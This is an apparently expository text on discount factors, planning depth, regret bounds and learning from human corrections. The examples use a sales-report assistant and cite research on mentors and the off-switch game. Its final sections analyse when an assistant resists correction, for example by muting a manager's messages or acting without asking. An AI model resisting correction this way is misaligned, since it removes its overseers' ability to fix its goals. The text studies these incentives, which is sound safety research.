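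A patient assistant can also overlook a later correction if its search is too shallow. Suppose it has γ = 0.99 but can search only 20 steps ahead. A correction at step 30 that raises the reward at every later step by 1 is worth 74 to it now. But its search tree ends ten steps before the correction and assigns zero value to the states at the end, so the planner's estimate includes none of that benefit. If saving the monthly figures takes any effort, the planner will discard them. Raising γ would make no difference, because the missing rewards are outside the tree.

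A planner also needs to look past the moment of correction to the steps that the correction improves. In the earlier example, preparation reduces reward by 5, the manager corrects the assistant half the time, and the correction adds 1 to the reward at each step from step 10 onwards. At γ = 0.99, the planner has to include twelve improved steps before the expected gain exceeds that loss, so it needs a depth of 22.

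### Bringing a correction within reach

The simplest remedy is to check the work earlier. If the manager looks at step 3 instead of step 10, the required depth falls from 22 to 14, and if the manager always looks, it falls to 9. With two actions per step, going from a depth of 22 to 9 cuts the number of sequences of the assistant's choices to search from about 4 million to 512. The early check still needs to catch the same mistake, but at step 3 there may be no table yet, and the manager would have to check the assistant's plan instead.

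A designer could also reward the assistant for passing the check, so that the benefit appears in the tree immediately. The assistant would then plan to get the manager to approve a table, which is a different goal from producing a correct report.

Another remedy is to replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree with learned estimates of what comes later. Kearns and colleagues note that their guarantee extends to this case, with a loss that depends on the largest error in the estimates. If no estimate is off by more than e, the resulting error at the top of the tree is at most γ^H·e. At γ = 0.99, zeros can be wrong by as much as 100. Estimates that are never wrong by more than 1 would reduce the precision-based horizon from 688 steps to 230. The Minecraft assistant described earlier is an extreme case because it did just as well when the researchers switched off its search after training.

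Learned estimates help with correction only if the training included corrections. If nobody ever corrected the assistant in training, it would have no evidence that monthly figures are worth more than a finished calendar table. Its estimates could then be least accurate in the states where preparation matters.

The planner could also search in larger steps. If it treats each ten-step stage of the sales report as one move and considers five ways of doing each stage, there are 5⁴ = 625 plans for the whole job. With two possible actions at each of the 40 steps, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The shorter search leaves out almost every possible sequence, possibly including the one that keeps the monthly figures, so a designer would have to include that one deliberately. The assistant should also be able to stop in the middle of a stage. Otherwise, a message that arrives just after a stage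 begins could wait nearly ten steps.

### How much lookahead a problem needs

These depths are for the worst case, and many problems need far less. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how much lookahead a problem requires in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They also call their measure the effective horizon, but it is a property of the problem, whereas the effective horizon described earlier comes from the discount factor. Their experiments used no discounting.

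The measure comes from a simple planner that tries every sequence of k actions and then plays on at random to the end, m times for each sequence. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average result and moves on to the next step. With A available actions, the effective horizon is the smallest value of

k + log_A(m)

that gives the planner at least an even chance of finding the best policy. The logarithm converts random playouts into steps of lookahead, since one more step multiplies the work by A.

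The effective horizon is about as long as the whole task if only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward. It is short if every correct action earns a reward immediately, and just as short if those rewards all arrive at the end, because every random playout reaches the end and collects them. Delay alone therefore doesn't make a problem hard for a planner that uses random playouts. An older measure, the effective planning window, excludes rewards beyond the lookahead, so the delayed version is a worst case under that measure.

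Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 games and grid worlds in which actions have predictable results. In about two-thirds of them, looking one step ahead and then assuming random play was enough to act optimally. They also compared several measures with the amount of training that PPO, a standard learning algorithm, needed to find the best policy. Among the tasks PPO solved, the rank correlation was 0.81 for their measure, the effective horizon, 0.69 for the planning window, and 0.24 for the worst-case formula. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon was at most 10.2.

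The result suggests that an assistant may need no deeper search to take late corrections into account, provided it plays its simulations through to the end and the simulated manager sometimes sends a correction. Suppose the manager's message comes at step 10, and using it takes three particular actions in a row, each chosen from four. A random playout gets all three right once in 64 tries. The planner then needs at least several dozen playouts per option, which adds about three steps to the effective horizon (log₄ 64 = 3). A message at step 30 would add the same amount, as long as random actions in between don't destroy the saved figures.

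All 155 test problems were deterministic, but whether the manager writes back is a matter of chance. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to problems with chance events. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that their measure is hard to calculate without a complete table of a problem's states and rewards, which nobody has for office work. The measure explains why a short search can succeed, but a designer couldn't use it to set the search depth for a sales assistant.

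### The Blackwell discount factor

In any problem with finitely many states and actions, an assistant's optimal choices stop changing once it is patient enough, meaning its discount factor γ is close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which the set of optimal policies no longer changes. This point always exists because the difference in value between two policies is a ratio of polynomials in γ. Unless the two values are always equal, they can cross only finitely many times, and after the last crossing the same policy stays ahead.

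If the calendar and monthly tables are the assistant's only options, the Blackwell discount factor is about 0.92, where their values cross. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.999 would not change which option is optimal.

In other problems, raising γ can reverse the choice of action more than once. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately. Another gives 0 at first, 6 one step later, and −8 the step after that, so its discounted value is 6γ − 8γ².

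| Discount factor | Pays 1 now | Pays 6, then costs 8 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | Pays 1 now |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.12 | Pays 6, then costs 8 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | Pays 1 now |

If the delayed option were preparing for a correction, an assistant would prepare at γ = 0.4 but not at 0.2 or 0.6. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the better of two policies can switch any number of times, at any chosen discount factors. So a designer who has tested an assistant at one value of γ can't assume that a version with a higher γ would handle corrections at least as well.

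The Blackwell discount factor would be a natural setting for an assistant if designers could find it. Grand-Clément and Petrik's general bound is too loose for this. For a problem with three states, rewards of at most 1 and all numbers in multiples of one-half, it guarantees settled choices only when γ is within about 10⁻²⁷ of 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) obtains much smaller polynomials by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Combining this result with a textbook bound on the roots of polynomials lowers the safe value of γ for the same problem to about 0.99.

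Even so, the true threshold for γ can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent can give up some reward for a small chance of a permanent gain. Suppose each attempt uses up 3 units of reward and succeeds only if nine consecutive events all occur, each with a one-in-ten chance. The chance of success is then one in a billion. If success yields 1 unit per step forever, it is worth about 1/(1−γ), so an attempt is worthwhile only if 1/(1−γ), the agent's effective planning horizon, exceeds 3 billion steps. With these numbers, the problem has only ten states. Preparing for a very unlikely correction with permanent benefits has the same structure, so no single value of γ is high enough for every problem.

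Planning with a high discount factor also takes more computation. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) notes that the number of iterations needed to solve a discounted game grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ). This is much slower than the exponential growth in computation for sparse sampling, but these iterative methods work through every state, which is impossible when the states are all the documents an assistant could write.

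*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell optimality to language models rewarded for correct answers. With no discounting, a short correct answer earns no more than a long one. With a discount factor γ just below 1, the best policy is the shortest of the most accurate ones. If γ is too low, the best policy gives up some accuracy to finish sooner. The same trade-off applies to waiting for a correction. If waiting ten steps for a manager's correction raises the chance of a correct report from 80% to 100%, waiting is worthwhile only when γ¹⁰ exceeds 0.8, or γ exceeds about 0.978.

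The Blackwell discount factor and Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon can differ completely, although Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, write that the two closely resemble each other. In the binary tree with one hidden reward, the effective horizon is as long as the task, because finding the right path takes an exhaustive search, but the Blackwell discount factor is 0, because every γ above zero favours the same path. An assistant in that tree would benefit from more search but not from more patience. In the choice between calendar and monthly tables, more patience would help instead, because an assistant with γ = 0.9 picks the calendar table however thoroughly it searches. Lefebvre and Durand's own results are about how a shorter horizon can work better when the assistant's model of its environment is inaccurate.

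### Newer versions of sparse sampling

Sparse sampling assumes that the simulator is accurate. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) changes the algorithm to plan for the worst case among all models close to the simulator. A parameter ρ sets how much probability the worst case may move from good outcomes to bad ones. The planner builds the same tree but replaces each average with a worst-case average. This version has a similar guarantee, and the computation it needs still grows exponentially with H.

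One test of the robust planner used FrozenLake, an eight-by-eight grid of slippery ice with holes, where the simulator understated the danger of slipping near the holes. When the simulator's error was largest, the robust planner scored 0.118 on average, compared with 0.080 for ordinary sparse sampling. When the error was smallest, the difference between them was within the margin of error. In another test, balancing a pole on a cart, the robust planner did worse than sparse sampling when the simulator was nearly right and better when it was badly wrong.

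Both planners looked only three steps ahead on the grid, although the goal was 14 moves away and γ was 0.99. Three steps were enough because the reward on each square rose towards the goal, so the planners could find a good direction with a short search. Frequent check-ins would likewise let an assistant plan only a short way ahead if each one gave a reliable sign of progress.

Planning for the worst case can also make an assistant give less weight to distant benefits. The guarantee assumes a failure state with a value of zero, and the worst case moves probability ρ towards it. If all the sampled next states are equally good, the robust planner multiplies their value by 1−ρ as well as by γ at each step. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, a benefit ten steps away keeps 0.32 of its value instead of 0.90. An assistant that plans for the worst case at every step would have less reason to prepare for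 a late correction. Shazman and colleagues limited this effect in their experiments by using the worst case only where they knew the simulator was unreliable.

*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) limits how quickly computation grows as a planner looks further ahead. Its planner draws one shared set of states for each future step, rather than separate next states for every action. It evaluates all the candidate actions against that set, giving more weight to the states that an action is more likely to produce. The number of states at each step therefore stays fixed, whereas in a tree it multiplies with each step.

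Under certain conditions, the number of simulator calls grows roughly as the fifth power of the depth. Going from 44 to 688 steps would multiply the calls by a little under a million, compared with about 10¹⁹⁴ for a tree with two branches at each step. The main condition is overlap: the shared states must cover what each action is likely to lead to. The result is consistent with Kearns and colleagues' lower bound because their tree has a separate future for every sequence of actions, so it lacks this overlap. The result also assumes accurate values at the final step.

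In one experiment, the planner looked 50 steps ahead to control a simulated object in a rotating frame, taking at most 0.7 seconds per decision. It matched or beat two tree planners that had up to a second, although only it ran on a graphics processor. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman caution that their experiments don't isolate the effect of planning depth, and the planner relied on a simple controller to suggest actions and estimate later rewards.

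Overlap is plausible for moving objects, where slightly different pushes lead to nearly the same place. It is less likely in office work. If all that matters is whether the assistant still has the monthly figures, a shared set of states can easily cover both possibilities. But if every edit produces a different report, the possible futures multiply at each step and the shared set soon covers very few of them. The assistant would then need to group reports that a correction would affect in the same way, such as all those from which it could still rebuild the fiscal quarters.

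## How the horizon affects learning from people

The sales assistant plans using estimates, made from limited experience, of how often the manager checks a table and which quarters the manager usually means. Errors in these estimates add up over a long plan, so looking further ahead can make an assistant's choices worse as well as slower.

### Planning with an inaccurate model

An agent can plan with one discount factor, γ, while its designers judge it by a larger one, γ_eval. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that when an agent's model comes from limited data, the agent can perform better under γ_eval by planning with the smaller γ.

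In their main theorem, the agent knows the rewards but has to learn how the environment responds. It sees n random outcomes of each action in each state, builds a model from the frequencies, and adopts the policy that is best in that model at γ. The planning loss is how much less this policy earns in the real environment than the best policy does, from the worst starting state. Except with a small probability f, the loss is at most

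Rmax·(γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2Rmax/(1−γ)²)·√(log(2SA|Π|/f)/(2n))

Here Rmax is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal at γ in at least one environment with the same rewards.

The part before the plus sign is the loss from short-sightedness. It equals Rmax times the gap between 1/(1−γ_eval) and 1/(1−γ), so it shrinks to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The part after the plus sign is the loss from model error, which grows with γ. A patient agent adds up more future steps, and the model may be wrong about each of them. The agent also chooses among more policies, so a bad one is more likely to look best by accident, which statisticians call overfitting.

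Jiang and colleagues prove that γ controls how many policies can be optimal. At γ = 0, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal (assuming no ties). Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of those that can be optimal, and with S states and A actions, the set contains at least A^(S−2) policies when γ is close to 1. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the set appears to grow gradually, so a designer can use γ to adjust its size in small steps.

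The table gives the bound for such a problem, with Rmax = 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and f = 0.05. For simplicity, every row uses the full count of 1,024 policies.

| Planning γ | Short-sightedness | Model error, n = 11,000 | Total | Model error, n = 1.1 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95 | 1.2 | 96 | 0.1 | 95 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 5.0 | 95 | 0.5 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 2.0 | 82 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 498 | 498 | 50 | 50 |

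With n = 11,000 samples of each action in each state, the total bound is lowest at γ = 0.9. With a hundred times as many samples, it is lowest at γ = 0.99. The horizon that minimizes the bound, 1/(1−γ), grows as the square root of n, so a horizon ten times as long needs a hundred times the data. Keeping the model-error part of the bound at a fixed size requires n to grow as 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is a 10,000-fold increase between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

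No policy can lose more than 100 here, so most of these totals guarantee very little. The experiments are better evidence of the size of the effect. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 sequences of ten random actions. Loss first fell and then rose as γ increased. The best γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, far below the 0.99 they used to evaluate the agent. It rose with the amount of data.

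Planning depth showed the same pattern. In a simulated task where a rover collects rocks, a tree-search planner did best at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated futures per decision rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. The simulator was accurate here, but a few simulations gave only a rough estimate of what it would produce.

A designer can choose γ by cross-validation, without knowing the size of the model error. Jiang and colleagues split the data into parts, planned with most of it at several values of γ, and kept the value that scored best on the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data they tested.

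### When the goal is hidden

Lefebvre and Durand extend the analysis to partial observability, where an agent receives only clues about the current state. Their bound depends on how much the agent's actions change what happens next and how much states differ in value. An agent that can't tell several states apart has to average over them, which tends to make both quantities smaller, so it loses less by planning only a short way ahead.

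One experiment used 10,000 random problems with ten states, merging the states into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. The Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy stops changing, tended to fall as observations became coarser. When every state looked the same, planning with a discount factor of 0 was already optimal. Another experiment trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a cart. With perfect sensors, the highest discount factor (0.98) scored best. With moderate sensor noise, a lower one could do better, and with heavy noise, no agent learned the task.

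In the random problems, the agent used only its latest observation and couldn't obtain a better one. The sales assistant can ask which quarters the manager means, so the case for a short horizon is weaker when the assistant is uncertain about something a person could explain.

Inverse reinforcement learning is closer to the manager's case, because the agent has to infer the reward function from a person's behaviour. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that knows how its environment works and sees N choices by an expert with discount factor γ₀. It infers a reward function and plans with its own γ. Except with probability f, its loss compared with the expert is at most

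(2Rmax/(1−γ)²)·√(log(S|Π|/(2f))/(2N)) + Rmax·(γ₀ − γ)/((1−γ₀)(1−γ))

This bound has the same form as Jiang and colleagues' bound, but with errors about the reward in place of errors about the environment. Π now contains the policies that are optimal under some reward function. The proof shows only that some reward function consistent with the demonstrations is close to the true one. Many others may fit the demonstrations equally well, and in practice a learning algorithm could pick one of those.

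In an earlier version of the paper, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) let N be the number of states the demonstrations visit. Their expert always makes the same choice in the same state, so one example is enough to show what the expert does there. By this count, a manager teaches the assistant no more by correcting the same mistake ten times than by correcting it once.

The experiments used four tasks with γ₀ = 0.99. Two were grids with rewards at a few goal squares. The simple grid was 10 by 10 squares with four goals, and the harder one was 15 by 15 with six. In the other two tasks, the reward on each square depended on nearby objects, through a linear formula in one and a nonlinear formula in the other. Xu and colleagues ran two standard algorithms on ten random versions of each task and counted the states in which the learner's action differed from the expert's.

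The best γ was below 0.99 in all four tasks and at every amount of data. Cross-validation chose values that led to almost as few errors as the best γ, and fewer than the expert's true discount factor. The best γ was high when demonstrations were very scarce, fell as they became more common, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues think it starts high because a learner with almost no examples gains more from extending them to nearby states than it loses by overfitting, and only a long horizon lets it extend them.

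### Few corrections and short horizons

With a moderate amount of data, a short planning horizon is often safer, but it also gives an assistant little reason to seek the corrections that would justify a longer one. In the earlier example, preparing for a correction at step 10 lowers reward by 5, so preparing is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.944. By Jiang and colleagues' bound for the ten-state problem, a γ that high becomes the best choice only after about 35,000 samples of each action in each state. An assistant that used one γ for everything would not seek any corrections before then.

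*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) gives some evidence that an added reward for information doesn't make up for a short planning horizon. It compares an ordinary planner with an agent that also values information for its own sake. Two of the tasks, a diagnosis task and a bandit task (choosing among options with unknown payoffs), require several observations before the right choice is clear. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, both agents behaved identically, making about six observations in the diagnosis task and two in the bandit task. At γ = 0.99, which gives a longer horizon, the agent that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 in the bandit task. In a third task, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ.

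One remedy is to start with a short horizon and lengthen it as data accumulates. *POMRL* (2022) studies this for an agent that learns across related tasks. More samples and accurate prior knowledge each lowered the agent's planning loss and raised its best discount factor, which means a longer horizon. An assistant that had already worked for many managers could therefore start with a longer horizon.

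Lengthening the horizon as data accumulates works if the data arrives regardless of what the assistant does. This was true in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, where the data came from random actions, and in those by Xu and colleagues, where an expert supplied it. It would also be true if a manager checked every table. But if corrections come only when the assistant asks or prepares for them, an assistant that starts with a short horizon will receive few corrections, so its horizon will stay short.

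Setting the horizon separately for each situation could make an assistant worse at learning from people. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) give each state its own planning horizon, which is shorter where the model's errors build up faster. This made learning more efficient in their experiments. But a sales assistant built this way might plan many steps ahead when querying a database, because it predicts the results well. It might plan only a step or two ahead when the outcome depends on what the manager wants, which is where corrections are most useful.

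The designer can avoid this circularity by using something other than the planning γ to determine when the assistant asks. For example, the designer could evaluate questions at γ_eval and everything else at the lower γ, or require the assistant to ask whenever a request is unfamiliar. The algorithms for asking a mentor described below use the second kind of rule.

### Regret

The results so far concern a fixed amount of data. Regret measures what a learner loses along the way. For a task that restarts after every H steps, the regret over K episodes is

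Regret(K) = Σₖ [V*(sₖ) − V^πₖ(sₖ)]

where sₖ is the starting state of episode k, V* is the expected total reward of the best policy, and V^πₖ is that of the policy the learner uses in that episode. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode tends to zero, and theorists say that the agent learns. For a discounted task without restarts, a common definition adds up the same difference at each of T steps, starting from whatever state the learner has reached.

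Theorists have largely settled how regret depends on the horizon for problems with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. In each row of the table, some algorithm achieves the listed rate once it has enough experience, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Regret | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes, same dynamics at every step | H√(SAK) | UCBVI |
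| Episodes, dynamics can differ by step | H^1.5·√(SAK) | MVP |
| Discounted, T steps | √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5 | UCBVI-γ |
| Episodes, same dynamics, total reward at most 1 | √(SAK) | MVP |

The last row is the "horizon-free" result. When each step can give a reward of up to 1, an episode of 400 steps has ten times as much reward to lose as one of 40, and regret grows partly for that reason. Limiting the total reward of an episode to 1 removes this effect. Regret then grows only logarithmically with H, so learning a long task takes barely more episodes than learning a short one.

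A sales report that the manager grades once, at the end, meets the assumption about total reward. The assumption about dynamics is harder to meet, because the manager's reactions may depend on how far the work has gone. If they do, the bound regains a factor of √H. Longer jobs also usually have more files and messages to track, which increases the number of states, S, that appears in every row.

The discounted row shows how learning time grows with patience. Dividing the bound by T gives a bound on the average loss per step. For a problem with ten states and two actions, we can use this to calculate how many steps are enough for the average loss to fall to a chosen level.

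| γ | Loss of 10% of the maximum value | Loss of 1 unit of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
| 0.99 | 200,000 steps | 20 million steps |
| 0.999 | 2 million steps | 20 billion steps |

The learning time grows as 1/(1−γ) for a proportional loss, so it is always 2,000 times the horizon. For a fixed loss, it grows as 1/(1−γ)³. At forty steps per report, even 20,000 steps would be 500 sales reports. These learners start with no knowledge and treat every state separately, whereas a language model starts out knowing a lot. The table is therefore a guide to how fast the learning time grows, not a forecast of how long a language model would take.

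### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Learners with low regret work by trial and error, which fails if one trial can do irreparable damage. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In another environment, the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by acting, and whatever it does, it has a substantial chance of permanent failure in at least one of them. The sales assistant would enter a trap if it deleted the only copy of the raw figures.

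Ordinary regret bounds avoid the problem by assumption. Episodic bounds assume that the environment resets, which gives the learner new raw figures each time. The discounted bound measures loss from the state the learner has already reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent that has fallen into a trap then counts as successful, because no action could do better from there. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter.

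### Delegating an action to an advisor

Kosoy's solution lets the agent hand any single action to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a fixed interval.
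2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would ever take that action in this state, according to every hypothesis still under consideration.
3. If every hypothesis agrees that the advisor might, the agent acts. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates its probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis that falls below a threshold.

The check in step 2 protects the agent because the theorem assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. Anything the advisor might do is therefore safe, at least while the true hypothesis remains under consideration. The theorem also assumes that the advisor takes the best long-run action with some minimum probability in every state, but the advisor may choose poorly the rest of the time. An agent that always delegated would do no better than the advisor, so it has to learn to make better choices itself.

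Kosoy measures regret from the first step, as a fraction of the largest possible discounted reward. This regret is at most a constant times (1−γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows as 1/(1−γ)^(1/4). If the horizon, 1/(1−γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the agent makes only about ten times as many requests for help in total.

The agent's threshold for discarding a hypothesis shrinks as (1−γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor, and the interval in step 1 grows at the inverse rate. Leaving out constants, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps discards a hypothesis when its probability falls below 10%, and one with a horizon of 100 million steps waits until it falls below 1%. An assistant that lengthens its horizon as it learns may therefore have already discarded the true hypothesis, using a threshold that was acceptable only for the shorter horizon.

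The assumption about the advisor also requires the person to be patient. Kosoy defines a trap by its effect on long-run value, as γ approaches 1. Suppose an action earns 1 now but loses 1 at every step from step 50 onwards. A manager with δ = 0.9 values the later loss at about 0.05, so they would take the action. The agent would then learn from the manager that a trap is safe.

### Asking a mentor for help

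Kosoy's theorem covers only a finite number of states and hypotheses, but a sales assistant will rarely see exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity between situations. The paper assumes that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The agent is scored on its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, and the agent never observes how close it came to one.

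This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, its chance of catastrophe can approach 1 even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right answer, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1. A wrong action then has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is roughly 1 in 77,000.

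The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, which excludes a policy made up of 10,000 unrelated answers. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies. It asks the mentor for help at random moments and uses the answers to adjust the weights, and otherwise it follows one of the candidates. It also asks when the most similar case in which the mentor took the proposed action is still too different from the current one. Both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks then tend to zero as the horizon T grows.

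The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. The average reward the agent loses per step, compared with the mentor, tends to zero. Unlike Kosoy's advisor, the mentor doesn't have to be safe, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so an assistant may confuse fiscal years if its manager regularly does.

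| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Plaut and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the advisor | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | Learnable policy that carries over to similar cases | Same as 2024 |
| Standard of comparison | Best possible policy | Mentor's safety | Mentor's reward |
| Growth in requests for help | 1/(1−γ)^(1/4) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

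In the last row, n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and both algorithms ask much more often as it grows. Over a million steps, again ignoring constants, the 2025 algorithm asks on about 3% of steps when n = 1 and 53% when n = 10, while the 2024 algorithm asks on about 10% and 72%. An office request could easily take more than ten dimensions to describe. Similarity between requests may also be hard to measure, since adding the word "fiscal" changes which report is right.

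In the 2025 algorithm, the agent asks for help more readily on longer tasks, because small risks have more time to add up. It asks when a situation's distance from familiar ones exceeds T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of steps in the task. With n = 1, this threshold is 0.1 for a task of 100 steps and 0.01 for one of 10,000. The agent follows this fixed rule, so it doesn't have to judge a question worthwhile before asking it.

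### The first horizon

A low-regret agent can still behave badly throughout its first horizon (the first 1/(1−γ) steps). The ordinary discounted bound allows a regret of √(SA)/(1−γ)² over that period. The largest possible regret is 1/(1−γ)², so an agent can fail completely and still satisfy the bound. At γ = 0.999, the manager could see a thousand useless steps from an agent with the best regret bound available.

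Kosoy's guarantee is stronger because it measures regret from the start. The first horizon carries about 63% of the total discounted weight, so if the best policy earns the full reward at every step, an agent with a regret of 0.1 must earn some reward in that period. It could still earn nothing for about the first tenth of it. But the horizon must be very long before the bound reaches 0.1. With two hypotheses, two actions, an advisor who is right half the time and favourable values for the remaining constants, it must be about 3.5 million steps. With ten hypotheses, it must be about 180 billion.

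Plaut and colleagues' agents are probably safest at the start, when almost every situation is unfamiliar and the mentor makes most of the choices. But this puts most of the manager's work at the start and most of the benefit later, the arrangement an impatient manager has least reason to accept. Neither Kosoy nor Plaut and colleagues model the manager's decision about whether to accept it. Their advisors answer every request immediately, before the agent acts, so the correction delay is zero and the person's own discount factor, δ, is not part of the calculation.

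## When a longer horizon makes an assistant defer and when it makes it resist

Plaut and colleagues' agents follow the mentor's answer whenever they ask for one. An assistant that weighs corrections could instead try to prevent them, for example by muting the manager's messages until it has finished the sales report. Whether this benefits the assistant depends on what it thinks a correction means, and its horizon determines how much it stands to gain or lose.

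### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, and it has three moves:

1. It can carry out the plan without asking, which yields U.
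2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can announce the plan and wait. The person then lets it proceed, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets a plan of value U proceed. A perfectly rational person stops only plans with negative value. Waiting is then never worse than acting, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad.

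Suppose the sales assistant is about to email its report to the whole company. The report is worth 10 if it uses the right quarters and −10 if it doesn't, and the assistant is 60% sure the quarters are right. Sending the report is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 because a rational manager would stop a wrong report. Δ is therefore 4. If the assistant is 95% sure, Δ falls to 0.5, and if it is certain, Δ is zero.

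Managers also make mistakes. If the assistant is right with probability p (at least one-half) and the manager makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and sending is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is therefore better only if the manager is wrong less often than the assistant (e < 1 − p). An assistant that is 95% sure would defer only to a manager with an error rate below 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

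In their own model of human error, people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

where π′(U) is how steeply the chance of permission rises with the plan's value, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The part before the minus sign is the value of what the person knows, and the rest is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. With μ and σ both equal to 1, Δ is 0.08 for a perfectly rational person. It is −0.13 for someone who would let a plan worth 1 proceed only 73% of the time, so the robot acts without asking.

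Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. The robot is most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Excess uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### How the horizon changes the incentive

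The off-switch game lasts one round, so the discount factor γ plays no part in it. As an illustration rather than a published result, we can add time with the multiplier used earlier for a correction that changes every reward from step d onwards:

γ^d/(1−γ)

An assistant that is uncertain about its goal treats a correction as information about that goal, so it expects to gain from it. An assistant with a fixed goal judges the correction by its current goal and expects to lose, because it would spend the later steps working towards something else. A longer horizon multiplies the expected gain and the expected loss by the same factor, so it strengthens the first assistant's incentive to defer and the second's incentive to resist.

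With the earlier example's ten-step delay, a gain or loss of 1 per step, and a penalty of 5 for either waiting or resisting, neither assistant waits or resists at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.95, the uncertain assistant waits for the correction and the fixed-goal assistant resists it. Both switch at about γ = 0.916. A short horizon therefore removes the fixed-goal assistant's reason to resist only when the correction is distant. At γ = 0.9, it would still accept the penalty of 5 to prevent any correction six or fewer steps away.

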